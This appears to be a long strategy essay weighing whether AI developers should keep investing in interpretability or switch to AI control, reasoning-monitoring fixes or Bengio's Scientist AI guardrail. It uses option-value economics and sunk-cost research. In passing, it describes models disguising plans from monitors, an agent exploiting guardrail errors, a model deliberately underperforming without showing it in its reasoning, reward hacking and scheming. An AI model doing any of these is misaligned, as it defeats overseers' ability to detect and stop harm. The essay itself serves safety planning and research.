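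In July 2026 Bengio's team published the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and that nothing in the training pushes the system towards that. Bengio compares the trained system to a network with random weights, which could carry out a difficult harmful plan only by astronomical luck. He says that under the paper's conditions the trained system would also have an exponentially small chance of doing so. This guarantee covers harm the system does of its own accord, but not harm people use it to do.

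It also applies only if developers train the system from scratch. LawZero plans to start more modestly, by training small models and further training existing ones. Bengio thinks the mathematics probably won't apply to the first, rough systems but that they could still be useful. The version with a guarantee therefore has the longest lead time.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Bengio wants to build a full agent on the same principles later.

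#### What it would cost

Wiblin estimated that using a Scientist AI as a monitor would require about twice as much computing power, because the developer would have to build two equally capable models. Bengio called this roughly right. Earlier in the interview, he said a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. But when he launched LawZero, he told The Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Both statements can be true if recognising a harmful plan takes much less computing power than making one. LawZero would have to show this against frontier models, which may disguise their plans.

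A full agent would need about as much computing power as the best existing models. Wiblin puts the cost in the billions of dollars. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with governments' help. LawZero therefore has to persuade a company or a government to pay for the final stage.

Bengio believes the design might turn out more capable than current models, because it has to reason in explicit steps that others can check. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in it if that were likely. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. This is a fair explanation of their lack of interest, but it also means they are less likely to pay for a full-scale version soon.

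#### Turning the predictor into an agent

Critics have objected that a non-agentic system is too easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask a predictor with no goals of its own how likely each of many actions is to achieve a particular goal, and then carry out the one most likely to succeed.

Bengio accepts that this is possible and plans to build his agent this way. He worries that the part choosing actions might exploit mistakes in the guardrail, the part judging harm. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. A single harmful action will rarely get through, but a program that searches through 100,000 of them will find about ten that do, and it may choose one that serves the goal well.

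Bengio's answer is to train one network for both jobs at once, so that the search doesn't push into areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. The system would also estimate its own uncertainty and reject questions it can't judge reliably. This is a reasonable approach for a developer that wants a safe agent, but the mathematics published in July covers only the non-agentic predictor. The approach also doesn't stop a thief or a careless customer from running the predictor without the guardrail. Bengio acknowledges that someone could simply remove the guardrail, and says that technical safety is therefore not enough without international agreements.

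If the design works, it could in principle remain safe at levels of capability where control would fail, because it doesn't depend on outsmarting a hostile system. A guardrail on someone else's agent has to keep up as the agent becomes more capable.

#### How long it might take

Bengio says that Scientist AI won't take a decade, and that the next year or two should go into engineering and stronger demonstrations. He gives no date for a frontier-scale system. One to three years seems a reasonable estimate for a guardrail that companies could rely on, given the demonstrations planned for 2027. A full system probably needs three to six years: one or two to become convincing, one or two to raise the money and prepare, and one or two for training and testing.

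AI tools could shorten this work, as they have other engineering work. But Bengio's most urgent request to companies is not to use untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI, since it could plant flaws that nobody notices. If LawZero follows the same rule, it will gain less from AI than its competitors.

### What the lead times imply

The table uses the latest-start formula and these estimates to show how long a developer can wait after December 2026 before starting and still have a 70% chance of being ready in time.

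| Alternative | Estimated lead time | Median of 2 years | Median of 4 years | Median of 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the monitoring of written reasoning | 0.5–1.5 years | 6 months at most | 7–19 months | 5.7–6.7 years |
| Control for the next generation or two | 1–3 years | no time left | 13 months at most | 4.2–6.2 years |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | 1–3 years | no time left | 13 months at most | 4.2–6.2 years |
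| Scientist AI as a full system | 3–6 years | too late | too late | 1.2–4.2 years |

With a four-year median, a developer that expects control to take one year can wait until early 2028, while one that expects it to take three years should have started in early 2026. Since the lead times are guesses and nobody knows which is right, waiting is hard to justify unless a developer is fairly confident that it won't need control for more than a decade.

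A full Scientist AI misses the 70% target for both of the shorter medians, but that isn't a reason to drop it. With a four-year median, a start today gives it a 35–59% chance of being ready in time, and with a two-year median, 13–35%. These figures assume that it works. If q is the chance that a method works at all, the latest start for an overall chance of p is

w ≤ m × log₂(q/p) − L.

If q is below p, no start date is early enough. For a method with q = 50%, a lead time of three years and a four-year median, even an overall target of 30% requires starting now.

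Starting several alternatives protects a developer against the failure of any one method, but much less against dangerous systems arriving early. If they arrive in nine months, every project that takes a year or more will be unfinished. Only safeguards that a developer can put in place within months help in that case, which is a reason to staff and fund basic control and the repair of reasoning monitoring first.

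In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin gave another argument for putting quick fixes first. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% and patching the worst problems would bring it down to 10%. The patches would cut the risk by 40 percentage points, and even a perfect method could then cut it by only 10 more. Bengio answered that the two approaches don't exclude each other, and that his would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. He also doubts that patches will keep working as models get smarter. If he is right, the risk will rise back above 10%, and the slow project is worth more than the 10 points in Wiblin's example. Its long lead time is then a reason to start it alongside the quick fixes rather than after them.

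### Where the alternatives need interpretability

Some of the alternatives use interpretability tools, so a developer can't close its interpretability team to pay for them all. Control uses these tools mainly to keep costs down. Suppose a full-size monitor costs as much to run as the model it watches. Having it read everything doubles the cost. If a probe first picks out the most suspicious 2% of activity, the monitor adds only about 2%, but any harmful actions the probe misses never reach the monitor. If the probe misses 20% of harmful actions and the monitor misses 10% of those it reads, together they catch 72%, compared with 90% for the monitor alone. A developer without probes would have to pay to monitor everything or leave much of the activity unread.

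Google DeepMind thinks interpretability has a limited advantage in AI control but sees further uses for it. Researchers could use it to investigate alarms and identify the false ones, and to look for internal signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. The second use matters more now that Astra has deliberately underperformed without revealing it in its reasoning.

As monitoring of written reasoning weakens, it depends more on interpretability. Pachocki wants to combine it with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals, and Goodfire's probes have already caught cases of reward hacking that monitors of the written reasoning missed. Google DeepMind expects the field will eventually move to models that reason in vectors instead of words. If that happens, nobody will be able to read the reasoning without a tool that translates it back into language. Natural language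 autoencoders do something similar for ordinary activations, but it isn't clear which of today's experimental models resemble the future models such a tool would have to work on.

Scientist AI would lose the least because its hypotheses are in ordinary language, so users can ask about them directly. Bengio says this avoids part of the problem that interpretability tries to solve. He concedes that the network could still hold other beliefs that never appear in language. Checking for these, or testing whether training had met the conditions of the proof, would still require looking inside the network.

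The tools these alternatives need come mostly from pragmatic interpretability, and none of them requires a full account of a network's mechanisms. Switching to the alternatives could therefore move people off the ambitious work while keeping those who build probes, investigate incidents and translate activations.

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that only 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering networks. LawZero launched with just over a dozen researchers, so even 20 people moving there from reverse engineering would have more than doubled that number. How soon people could contribute would depend on which alternative they moved to. Those who train probes or run auditing games could probably start on control within weeks, since they already know how to collect examples of bad behaviour and measure what a detector misses.

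Work on written reasoning would also suit many interpretability researchers. For example, researchers supervised by Google DeepMind's team measure how much a sentence in a model's reasoning matters by rerunning the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then comparing how often the model reaches the right answer. This is much like disabling part of a network to see what changes. But Scientist AI needs people who can prepare very large datasets and run large training jobs, which an interpretability researcher might take many months to learn. A developer that plans to move interpretability researchers to such a project should add those months to its lead time.

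## When it pays to wait for more evidence

A developer that starts on an alternative today does so without knowing whether interpretability would have worked. It might find out after another year of research. The value of information is how much better the developer can expect its decision to turn out if it sees that evidence first. But waiting a year to start the alternative also delays when it will be ready. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for forests, factories and oil wells, whose owners can usually wait without great loss.

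### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. The owner can preserve the forest now and still log it next year, but can't undo logging. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain benefit with its expected value and picks the option with the larger total. This makes logging look better than it is, because it leaves out what the owner could learn by waiting.

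The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. Preserving a forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and clearing it for farming later is worth 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, committing to preservation is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out, then keeping the forest only if it contains something valuable, is worth (320 + 140)/2 = 230 on average. That is 40 more than committing now, and the whole difference comes from learning what the forest contains.

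Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this gain in a general form:

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where A and B are the uncertain payoffs of the two choices and E stands for the expected value. The first term is the average result for someone who chooses after learning, and the second is the result for someone who has to choose before. The difference is never negative, since a person can always ignore what they learn. It is zero if the same choice is best whatever they learn.

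In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A company that builds a factory can't get its money back, and it also gives up the chance to see where prices go before deciding. Dixit and Pindyck count that lost chance as part of the cost of investing, so a factory that is expected only to break even isn't worth building yet.

Waiting helps only if the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if more information can't resolve the uncertainty. For example, a developer could spend a year improving reconstruction scores and learn little about whether verification is possible.

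### When both choices are hard to reverse

In the forest example, only one choice is irreversible, but for a developer both are. A disbanded interpretability team is slow to rebuild, especially in such a small field, and a lost year of lead time can't be recovered.

Climate policy has the same structure. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better science. But some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut early. Fisher, who helped start this literature, concluded that theory alone doesn't settle which reason is stronger. The judge Richard Posner compared modest cuts now to buying an option to stop the warming more cheaply later. Sunstein thinks waiting to learn makes sense only when little is lost by waiting. Starting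 on control early is an option in Posner's sense, since the developer can drop it if interpretability succeeds.

Long lead times also weaken the usual argument that uncertainty favours waiting. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) found that if a project takes long enough to build, more uncertainty can encourage investment, up to a point. A company that waits for good news may finish its factory after the good years have passed, while one that has already started can often abandon the project if the news is bad.

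In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that the main reason to delay work against an existential risk is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help. He thought specific research done decades early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But he assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. With two to four years left, that reason for delay is much weaker.

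Ord also gives reasons to start some work early. One is course setting, since it is more useful to find out early that an effort is going in the wrong direction. Another is serial depth, meaning that some work has to go through stages that extra people can't speed up much. He was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. A control system has about that lead time, so even this modest version of the argument gives a developer in late 2026 a reason to start now.

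### One more year of interpretability, or switching now

Suppose there is a 30% chance that interpretability is tractable, meaning that researchers can make verification work. If it is tractable, verification will be ready in three years and will prevent a catastrophe 90% of the time. Otherwise it is useless. An alternative takes two years and prevents a catastrophe 50% of the time. As before, the date of need has a median of m years and a constant hazard, so a method that takes L years is ready in time with probability 2^(−L/m).

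Take m = 4. If the developer switches now, its chance of having a safeguard that is ready in time and works is

0.5 × 2^(−2/4) = 35.4%.

If it never switches, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9 × 2^(−3/4), or 16.1%.

It could also spend one more year on interpretability and then run a test that shows for certain whether interpretability is tractable. If it is, the developer continues and finishes two years later. If it isn't, the developer switches, and the alternative also takes two more years. Either way, something is ready at the end of year three, with a 59.5% chance of being in time:

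- Tractable: 0.3 × 0.9 × 59.5% = 16.1%
- Not tractable: 0.7 × 0.5 × 59.5% = 20.8%

The total is 36.9%, so a perfect test is worth waiting for, but only by 1.5 percentage points.

The gain is small because two larger effects largely cancel. If the developer could see the result today, its chance would rise from 35.4% to 40.8%, because it would know when to stay with interpretability. Waiting a year for the result lowers the chance by 3.9 points, because it delays the alternative in the 70% of cases where the developer needs it. The table shows the same calculation for the other two medians, in percentage points.

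| Median date of need | Switching now | Gain from knowing today | Cost of the year's delay | Net effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25.0% | +2.0 | −5.1 | −3.1 |
| 4 years | 35.4% | +5.4 | −3.9 | +1.5 |
| 14 years | 45.3% | +9.7 | −1.5 | +8.2 |

A longer timeline makes the delay less harmful and the information more valuable, because interpretability is more likely to be ready in time if it works. With these assumptions, waiting a year for a perfect test is worthwhile only if the median, m, is more than about 3.2 years. If the hazard rises in proportion to time instead of staying constant, waiting and switching have almost exactly the same chance of success at m = 4, about 42%.

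The term "option value" can be misleading here because economists use it for two different quantities. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the forest and factory versions measure different things, although Fisher called them formally equivalent. The forest version, or quasi-option value, is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait, while the factory version is the net value of waiting, given that one will learn.

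At m = 2, a developer that waits a year and learns nothing should then switch, with a 17.7% chance of success. If the year instead provides a perfect test, its chance is 21.9%, so the quasi-option value is 4.2 points. Even with that test, waiting is 3.1 points worse than switching now. Expecting to learn a lot from another year of interpretability may therefore not be enough reason to wait.

### How accurate the test has to be

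No real test is perfect, so suppose this one is correct with probability a, whether or not interpretability is tractable, and that the developer follows the result.

| Interpretability | Test result | Probability | What the developer does | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Right | 0.3a | Continues | 0.9 |
| Tractable | Wrong | 0.3(1 − a) | Switches | 0.5 |
| Not tractable | Right | 0.7a | Switches | 0.5 |
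| Not tractable | Wrong | 0.7(1 − a) | Continues | 0 |

Multiplying the last column by the probabilities and adding up gives 0.15 + 0.47a. Since everything is ready at the end of year three, waiting beats switching now if

2^(−3/m) × (0.15 + 0.47a) > 0.5 × 2^(−2/m),

or

a > (0.5 × 2^(1/m) − 0.15) / 0.47.

The test has to be about 95% accurate if the median m is 4, but only 80% accurate if m is 14. If m is 2, no test is good enough, because the formula gives a required accuracy of 119%. A developer that gives equal weight to all three medians needs a test that is about 92% accurate.

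A test can also be too inaccurate to be useful on any timeline. After the year, both routes need two more years, so the developer should continue only if the chance that interpretability is tractable is above 0.5/0.9, or 56%. If a test is less than about 74% accurate, passing it can't raise that chance from 30% to 56%. The developer would switch whatever the result, so the test would be useless even if running it took no time or money.

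Wrongly concluding that interpretability is tractable is worse than wrongly concluding that it is intractable. The first error leaves the developer with nothing instead of a 50% safeguard, while the second leaves it with a 50% safeguard instead of a 90% one. The first error is also the more common danger here, because interpretability is more likely to be intractable. At m = 4, a test that passes every tractable approach is worth a year only if it passes at most 7% of intractable ones. A test that passes no intractable approaches can reject up to 21% of tractable ones and still be worth a year. So researchers should design demanding tests, even if a tractable approach sometimes fails them.

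These results depend at least as much on the other assumptions. At m = 4, even a perfect test isn't worth waiting a year for if the chance of tractability is below 24%, or if the alternative is more than 55% effective. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica that found something similar. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A developer should probably estimate how well its alternative works before it argues about option value.

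### Paying for research in stages

A developer can review the evidence every few months, instead of committing to a whole year, and stop when the outlook gets bad enough. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when to continue such a project. In their main model, a project passes through many small stages, the money spent on each stage can't be recovered, and the benefit comes only after the last one. The sponsor can quit at any point.

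Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. If σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, the sponsor should continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of those values of Y that are at least as large as μ.

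Suppose finishing a project will cost 10 and should bring a benefit of 8. A sponsor who had to decide once and for all would stop. If σ is 2, the right-hand side is about 8.5, which is less than the cost, so the sponsor should still stop. But if σ is 5, it is about 10.1, and the sponsor should continue for now. The project might turn out much better than expected, and if it turns out worse, the sponsor can quit before paying for the rest. When σ is above about 1.25 times C, it is worth continuing even if the expected benefit is zero.

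Defenders of interpretability can therefore reasonably argue that a low expected value today is not enough reason to stop, because the research is highly uncertain and the developer can stop it later. But the same argument applies to control and to Scientist AI, which are also uncertain and which a developer can also abandon. The model also has no deadline. Its sponsor loses money by continuing with a bad project, while an AI developer loses lead time for an alternative.

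Roberts and Weitzman also leave out sudden breakthroughs, because they assume that each small stage changes expectations only slightly. Interpretability may not develop that smoothly. Few people could have predicted from a steady trend how much natural language autoencoders would help AI auditors. If progress comes in jumps, a few months without progress are weaker evidence about the future than the model implies.

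Their advice on the order of work is more directly useful. A sponsor that can choose which stage to do first should start with the one that gives the most information for its cost. An oil company, for example, does a seismic test before it builds a rig. For a developer with short timelines, time is the main constraint, so it should start with the experiments that give the most information per month.

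The next table shows how much shorter tests help. The other assumptions are unchanged, and interpretability research continues during the test. Each figure is the accuracy at which waiting for the test becomes as good as switching now.

| Length of test | Median of 2 years | Median of 4 years | Median of 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97% | 85% | 77% |
| 6 months | not worth it | 88% | 78% |
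| 12 months | not worth it | 95% | 80% |

At m = 4, a three-month test that is wrong 15% of the time is as useful as a year-long test that is wrong 5% of the time.

Two short tests can do better still. Suppose the developer runs a three-month test that is 85% accurate and switches at once if interpretability fails. If it passes, the developer runs another three-month test of the same accuracy and continues with interpretability only if it passes again. If the errors of the two tests are independent, a hopeless approach passes both only about 2% of the time, and the developer's overall chance of success is 37.4%. That is slightly higher than if it waited a year for a perfect test, because most hopeless approaches fail in the first three months. If both tests miss the same flaws, the second test only delays the decision.

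### Working on both at once

So far the AI developer has worked on one thing at a time. Arrow and Fisher's problem also had only two choices, development or preservation. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible. The AI developer's equivalent is to start the alternative while the interpretability test is still running.

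If the budget is fixed, working on both projects at once slows each of them down. Suppose progress is proportional to the share of staff. With half the staff on each, interpretability and the alternative have both made half a year's progress when the test result arrives. The developer then puts everyone on whichever project the result favours. The table compares different ways to spend the first year at m = 4, with a perfect test at the end of it. Dates are given in years from now.

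| First year | Alternative ready, if chosen | Interpretability ready, if chosen | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the alternative, no test | 2.0 | never | 35.4% |
| Everyone on interpretability | 3.0 | 3.0 | 36.9% |
| Half on each | 2.5 | 3.5 | 37.4% |
| One fifth on interpretability, the rest on the alternative | 2.2 | 3.8 | 37.9% |
| Both at full speed, with extra staff | 2.0 | 3.0 | 40.8% |

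On a fixed budget, the hedge improves the odds only slightly. It helps most when a small team can run the test, because this causes little delay to work on the alternative. With a fifth of the staff on interpretability, the test has to be 91% accurate to justify the effort, rather than 95%. Keeping that fifth also retains experienced people, so a later return to interpretability wouldn't have to start with hiring.

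Extra money helps much more, because a developer that can run both projects at full speed gets the whole benefit of the test without losing lead time. At m = 2, this is the only plan in the table that beats switching immediately, with 27.0% against 25.0%.

The assumption that half the staff make half the progress is probably too pessimistic. Ord cites *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on software projects, for the observation that adding people to a project brings diminishing returns. If half the staff can do 70% of the work, the even split gives 38.7% at m = 4. The same may not hold for computing power, because training a large natural language autoencoder and running monitors on all of a company's agents compete for the same chips.

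A hedge also needs an end date. Suppose the developer splits its staff evenly and never chooses, so the alternative takes four years and interpretability takes six. At m = 4, the developer's chance of success is about 30%, even if the two methods make independent mistakes, which is worse than if it switched today. Working on both is valuable because it reduces the loss from deciding later, and a developer that keeps putting the decision off (often for psychological reasons) loses that benefit.

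### Which experiments would tell most per month

An experiment is informative if its likely result depends strongly on whether interpretability is tractable. In the year-long test example, the developer should continue only if the result raises its estimate of the chance of tractability from 30% to at least 56%. By Bayes' rule, the result has to be at least 2.9 times as likely if interpretability is tractable as if it isn't. For a three-month test at m = 4, the required ratio is about 4, because switching after three months would still finish the alternative fairly early.

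Most of the usual progress measures probably fall well short of this. Suppose that reconstruction scores have a 90% chance of improving next year if interpretability is tractable and a 70% chance if it isn't. An improvement would then raise the chance of tractability from 30% to about 36%, which is too small a change to affect what the developer should do. Rescoring GPT-2 XL's neurons by the 2023 procedure would also be quick, but probably no result should change anyone's safety plan.

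A difficult auditing game is much more promising. Suppose researchers take models like the hardest ones in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, where no tool helped much, and set a target to reach within three months. A tractable approach would have an 80% chance of reaching it, and a hopeless one would have only a 10% chance. Reaching the target would raise the probability that the approach is tractable from 30% to 77%, and missing it would lower that probability to about 9%. At m = 4, the test would increase the developer's overall chance of success from 35.4% to 36.2%, even though it delays the alternative by three months.

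For the result to mean much, the researchers should fix the target in advance and give the investigators no hints, such as which layer of the network to look at. AI agents can run many investigations in parallel, so the slow part is training new target models, but researchers can start with existing ones.

Researchers can also use the same runs to measure how much the mistakes of interpretability and black-box methods overlap. They only have to record which models each method missed, not just how many, which takes almost no extra time.

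A developer could also use older models to test quickly whether interpretability is keeping up with the frontier. It could plant the same flaws in each of its last four models and give them all to the same auditor with the same tools. If the miss rate rises from each model to the next, the tools are probably falling behind. The developer would see a trend spanning several years in a few months, instead of waiting for its next three models. Because the flaws are planted, a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

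Natural flaws are better evidence, but waiting a year after each release to see what users discover takes too long for anyone whose median timeline is two years. Marks's test is faster because it uses models whose faults are already known. However, a recent AI auditor's training data probably includes reports of GPT-4o's flattery, so the developer would do better to use unpublished faults from its own incident records.

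Some of the most useful experiments test a control system rather than interpretability. If they suggested that the system was 60% effective, a developer with a four-year median would have no reason to wait a year for even a perfect interpretability test. If they suggested 40%, such a test would add 4.4 percentage points. These experiments also don't reduce the lead time available for the control system, because the developer has to find its weaknesses anyway before relying on it.

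## Quitting too late and quitting too early

A developer can do this arithmetic correctly and still decide badly, because its estimates come from people, and those who know the most about interpretability have usually worked on it for years. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how past effort distorts such judgments, mostly in people who quit too late. A research field can also lose a good idea because its supporters gave up during a slow year. The interpretability teams that changed course in 2025 and 2026 risked quitting too late as well as too early.

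### Money that nobody can get back

A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. Heath (1995) states the textbook rule that decisions should compare future costs with future benefits and ignore sunk costs. If interpretability needs three more years and control needs two, a developer that has spent $10 million on interpretability faces the same choice between them as one that has spent $500 million.

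People often break this rule. In an experiment described in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), a college theatre sold season tickets at $15, $13 or $8. Over the next six months, buyers who had paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for each discount group. The tickets were the same, and nobody could get their money back by going. But a $2 discount made as much difference as a $7 one, so the effect doesn't seem to grow steadily with the amount paid.

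Coglode's *Sunk Cost Bias* describes how the same researchers asked 108 people to imagine running an airline. Some read that their $10 million project to build a new plane was 90% complete, with $1 million left to spend. Others read only a proposal to spend $1 million on developing the plane. In both versions, a competitor already had a better one. Of the 48 people with money already in the project, 41 would have spent the $1 million, compared with 10 of the 60 who were starting fresh.

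The groups differed in more than past spending, because only one had a nearly finished project, and some people may like to finish things. In interpretability, nobody can say what it would mean to be 90% of the way to verification. That removes one reason to carry on, but it also makes it easier for people to keep believing they are close if they want to.

Arkes and Blumer think people persist largely because they don't want to look wasteful. They quote a US senator who defended an over-budget canal, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, by arguing that stopping so late would waste the money already invested.

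Arkes and Blumer found that people who had already put money into a project thought it more likely to succeed. A developer that asks its interpretability team how likely interpretability is to work may therefore get too high an estimate. In the earlier example with a four-year median, waiting a year for a perfect test was worthwhile only if interpretability had at least a 24% chance of working. If the true chance is 20% and the team says 30%, the developer will wait, expecting to gain 1.5 percentage points, but will actually lose about 0.9.

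Better forecasts would not fully solve the problem. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told half of their participants the exact chance of success, which left little room for wishful estimates. Those participants still favoured projects that had already received money.

### Who should review the project

If people persist to justify their own decisions, someone else should review those decisions. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this explanation on 240 business students. According to Faster Than Normal, a business website, the students played a financial executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some made the first allocation themselves, and others inherited it from a predecessor. They then learned how the chosen division had done and allocated a second round of money.

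Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the $20 million available in the second round. Every other group averaged less than $10 million, including the group that had inherited a failing division.

This famous result has not replicated reliably. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed replication by Białek and colleagues in 2021 and mixed results from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022. Arkes and Blumer also found no consistent difference between people who had made the original decision and people who hadn't. The evidence that sunk costs influence people is therefore stronger than the evidence that personal responsibility is the reason.

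Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested the remedy in a working organisation instead of a classroom. They found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker make the later decision, but no support for another common recommendation, lowering the risk that comes with failure.

An AI developer can easily add a separate reviewer, and doing so probably helps a little. But the interpretability team still has to supply the evidence, because few outsiders could judge it, and the reviewer may have a different bias. The head of a control team, for example, would gain staff from a decision to switch. A reviewer with nothing to gain either way would be better, and so would criteria that everyone agreed on before the results came in.

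### What past work can rightly change

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to take past investment into account. People may have learned something from the investment, their reputation may depend on finishing, and limited money and time may make it hard to start something else. Past work can also make a project easier to finish.

Suppose a method takes five years to develop, and researchers have already done two. If the median estimate of the time until the method is needed is four years, they have a 59% chance of finishing in time, compared with 42% if they were starting from nothing. The two years already spent matter only because they reduce the work that remains.

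Interpretability researchers have built tools, made test models with planted flaws, and learned to use both. Much of this would be just as useful if they switched to another approach. For instance, a team can use the test models to check the monitors in a control system, so they aren't a reason to stay with interpretability. Knowledge of how one model's circuits work is harder to use elsewhere.

Past work on a project can be evidence for continuing or for quitting. If each stage has gone roughly as planned, the money spent suggests that the end is closer. If researchers have tried five methods and each has failed for a similar reason, the same spending suggests that the problem is harder than they thought. People who defend a project by pointing to how much has gone into it often assume, without checking, that the earlier work went well.

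Reputation is the most awkward case, because a decision that protects a company's reputation could still be bad for the world. A company that drops long projects at the first setback will struggle to recruit people for the next one, so it has a real reason to be patient. Amodei also set Anthropic's 2027 target in public, and withdrawing it would be embarrassing. But the company gets most of the benefit of protecting its reputation, while an unchecked model endangers everyone.

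A developer can separate these reasons from sunk costs by imagining a new manager who inherits the staff, tools, findings and public commitments but has no attachment to the earlier decisions. If that manager would drop the project, the developer is continuing it only because of sunk costs.

### Careers and repeated new starts

Sunk costs in a research field are mostly personal. Someone who has spent five years reverse-engineering neural networks has a reputation, colleagues and a sense of what good work looks like, all tied to that approach. Astral Codex Ten recounts that tens of millions of dollars also went into the field after the early successes of 2023.

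*The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes how setbacks can lock people into a course of action. People can often recover a loss by committing even more to the same course, so each setback becomes an argument for a larger commitment. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers this kind of choice. Google DeepMind notes that larger ones captured concepts that had previously been left unexplained. A substantial error remained, but someone who wanted to continue could always point to something that the next, larger version had found.

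Good scientists also try a new method after an old one fails, and at the time this can look exactly like escalation. One difference is whether the researchers said beforehand what would count as failure. Another is whether the new method avoids the problem that made the old one fail.

A team inside a company might also quit difficult long-term work too early because managers want visible results. Google DeepMind's team considers whether this applies to itself and concludes that it doesn't, saying it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. The team thinks there is a stronger pull toward doing too much curiosity-driven basic science, which many researchers find the most appealing kind of work.

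The team also found that its members' skills transferred well to other safety problems. That makes quitting easier for them, so they may be more willing to admit that an approach isn't working. A developer that wants honest advice from its interpretability researchers should tell them early that they will have good jobs whatever they conclude.

### A slow stretch before a breakthrough

The case against quitting early is that progress is uneven. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers were optimistic in 2023. In 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones, and teams that mapped the same AI reported different results. By September 2026, the field was starting to feel exciting again.

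Anyone who decided at the end of 2025 that researchers would learn little more from a model's activations would soon have looked wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their natural language autoencoders in May 2026. In October Cammarata reported that the prospects for understanding neurons might be far better than he had feared. testingthewaters points out that the leading companies keep their models' designs secret, so nobody outside them knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to those models, though it seems reasonable to expect some of the work to carry over.

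So a slow year is weak evidence that a field is finished. How weak depends on how rare breakthroughs are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an approach is tractable. If it is, breakthroughs arrive at random, with an average wait of b years. If it isn't, none ever comes. After t years without a breakthrough, the chance that the approach is tractable is

0.3e^(−t/b) / (0.3e^(−t/b) + 0.7).

If the date of need has a median of m years and a constant hazard, the chance that a tractable approach has its next breakthrough in time is

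m / (m + 0.69b).

The last column of the table uses a median of four years.

| Average wait, if tractable | Chance of tractability after one dry year | After three dry years | Chance that a tractable approach has its breakthrough in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 21% | 9% | 74% |
| 5 years | 26% | 19% | 54% |
| 10 years | 28% | 24% | 37% |

A defender of interpretability-based verification has to assume the same rate of breakthroughs when explaining a slow period as when predicting whether the next breakthrough will come in time. If breakthroughs come once a decade, three years without one is only weak evidence against the approach, but the next one will probably come too late. Someone who thinks they are frequent can be more hopeful about the deadline, but should also be more discouraged by each year without one.

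In this model, the expected wait for a breakthrough is also the same after three years without one as it was at the start. Researchers would still have to turn a breakthrough into a finished check, and if that takes two more years, the 74% in the top row falls to 53%.

Real breakthroughs may not be random in this way. Natural language autoencoders and Cammarata's study of neurons both relied on capable AI. If better AI drives progress in interpretability, breakthroughs will tend to come as AI becomes more capable, which is also when the danger grows. In that case, persisting through a slow stretch makes more sense than the table suggests, but there may be little time to use the results.

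### Google DeepMind drops full reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had changed its approach. It had mainly aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, hoping this would eventually help with safety. It now picks problems that matter for safety and judges its progress by proxy tasks on current models.

The team gives two reasons. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It also saw new opportunities, because models had begun to show behaviour, such as scheming and awareness of tests, that researchers could previously only imagine or build into toy examples.

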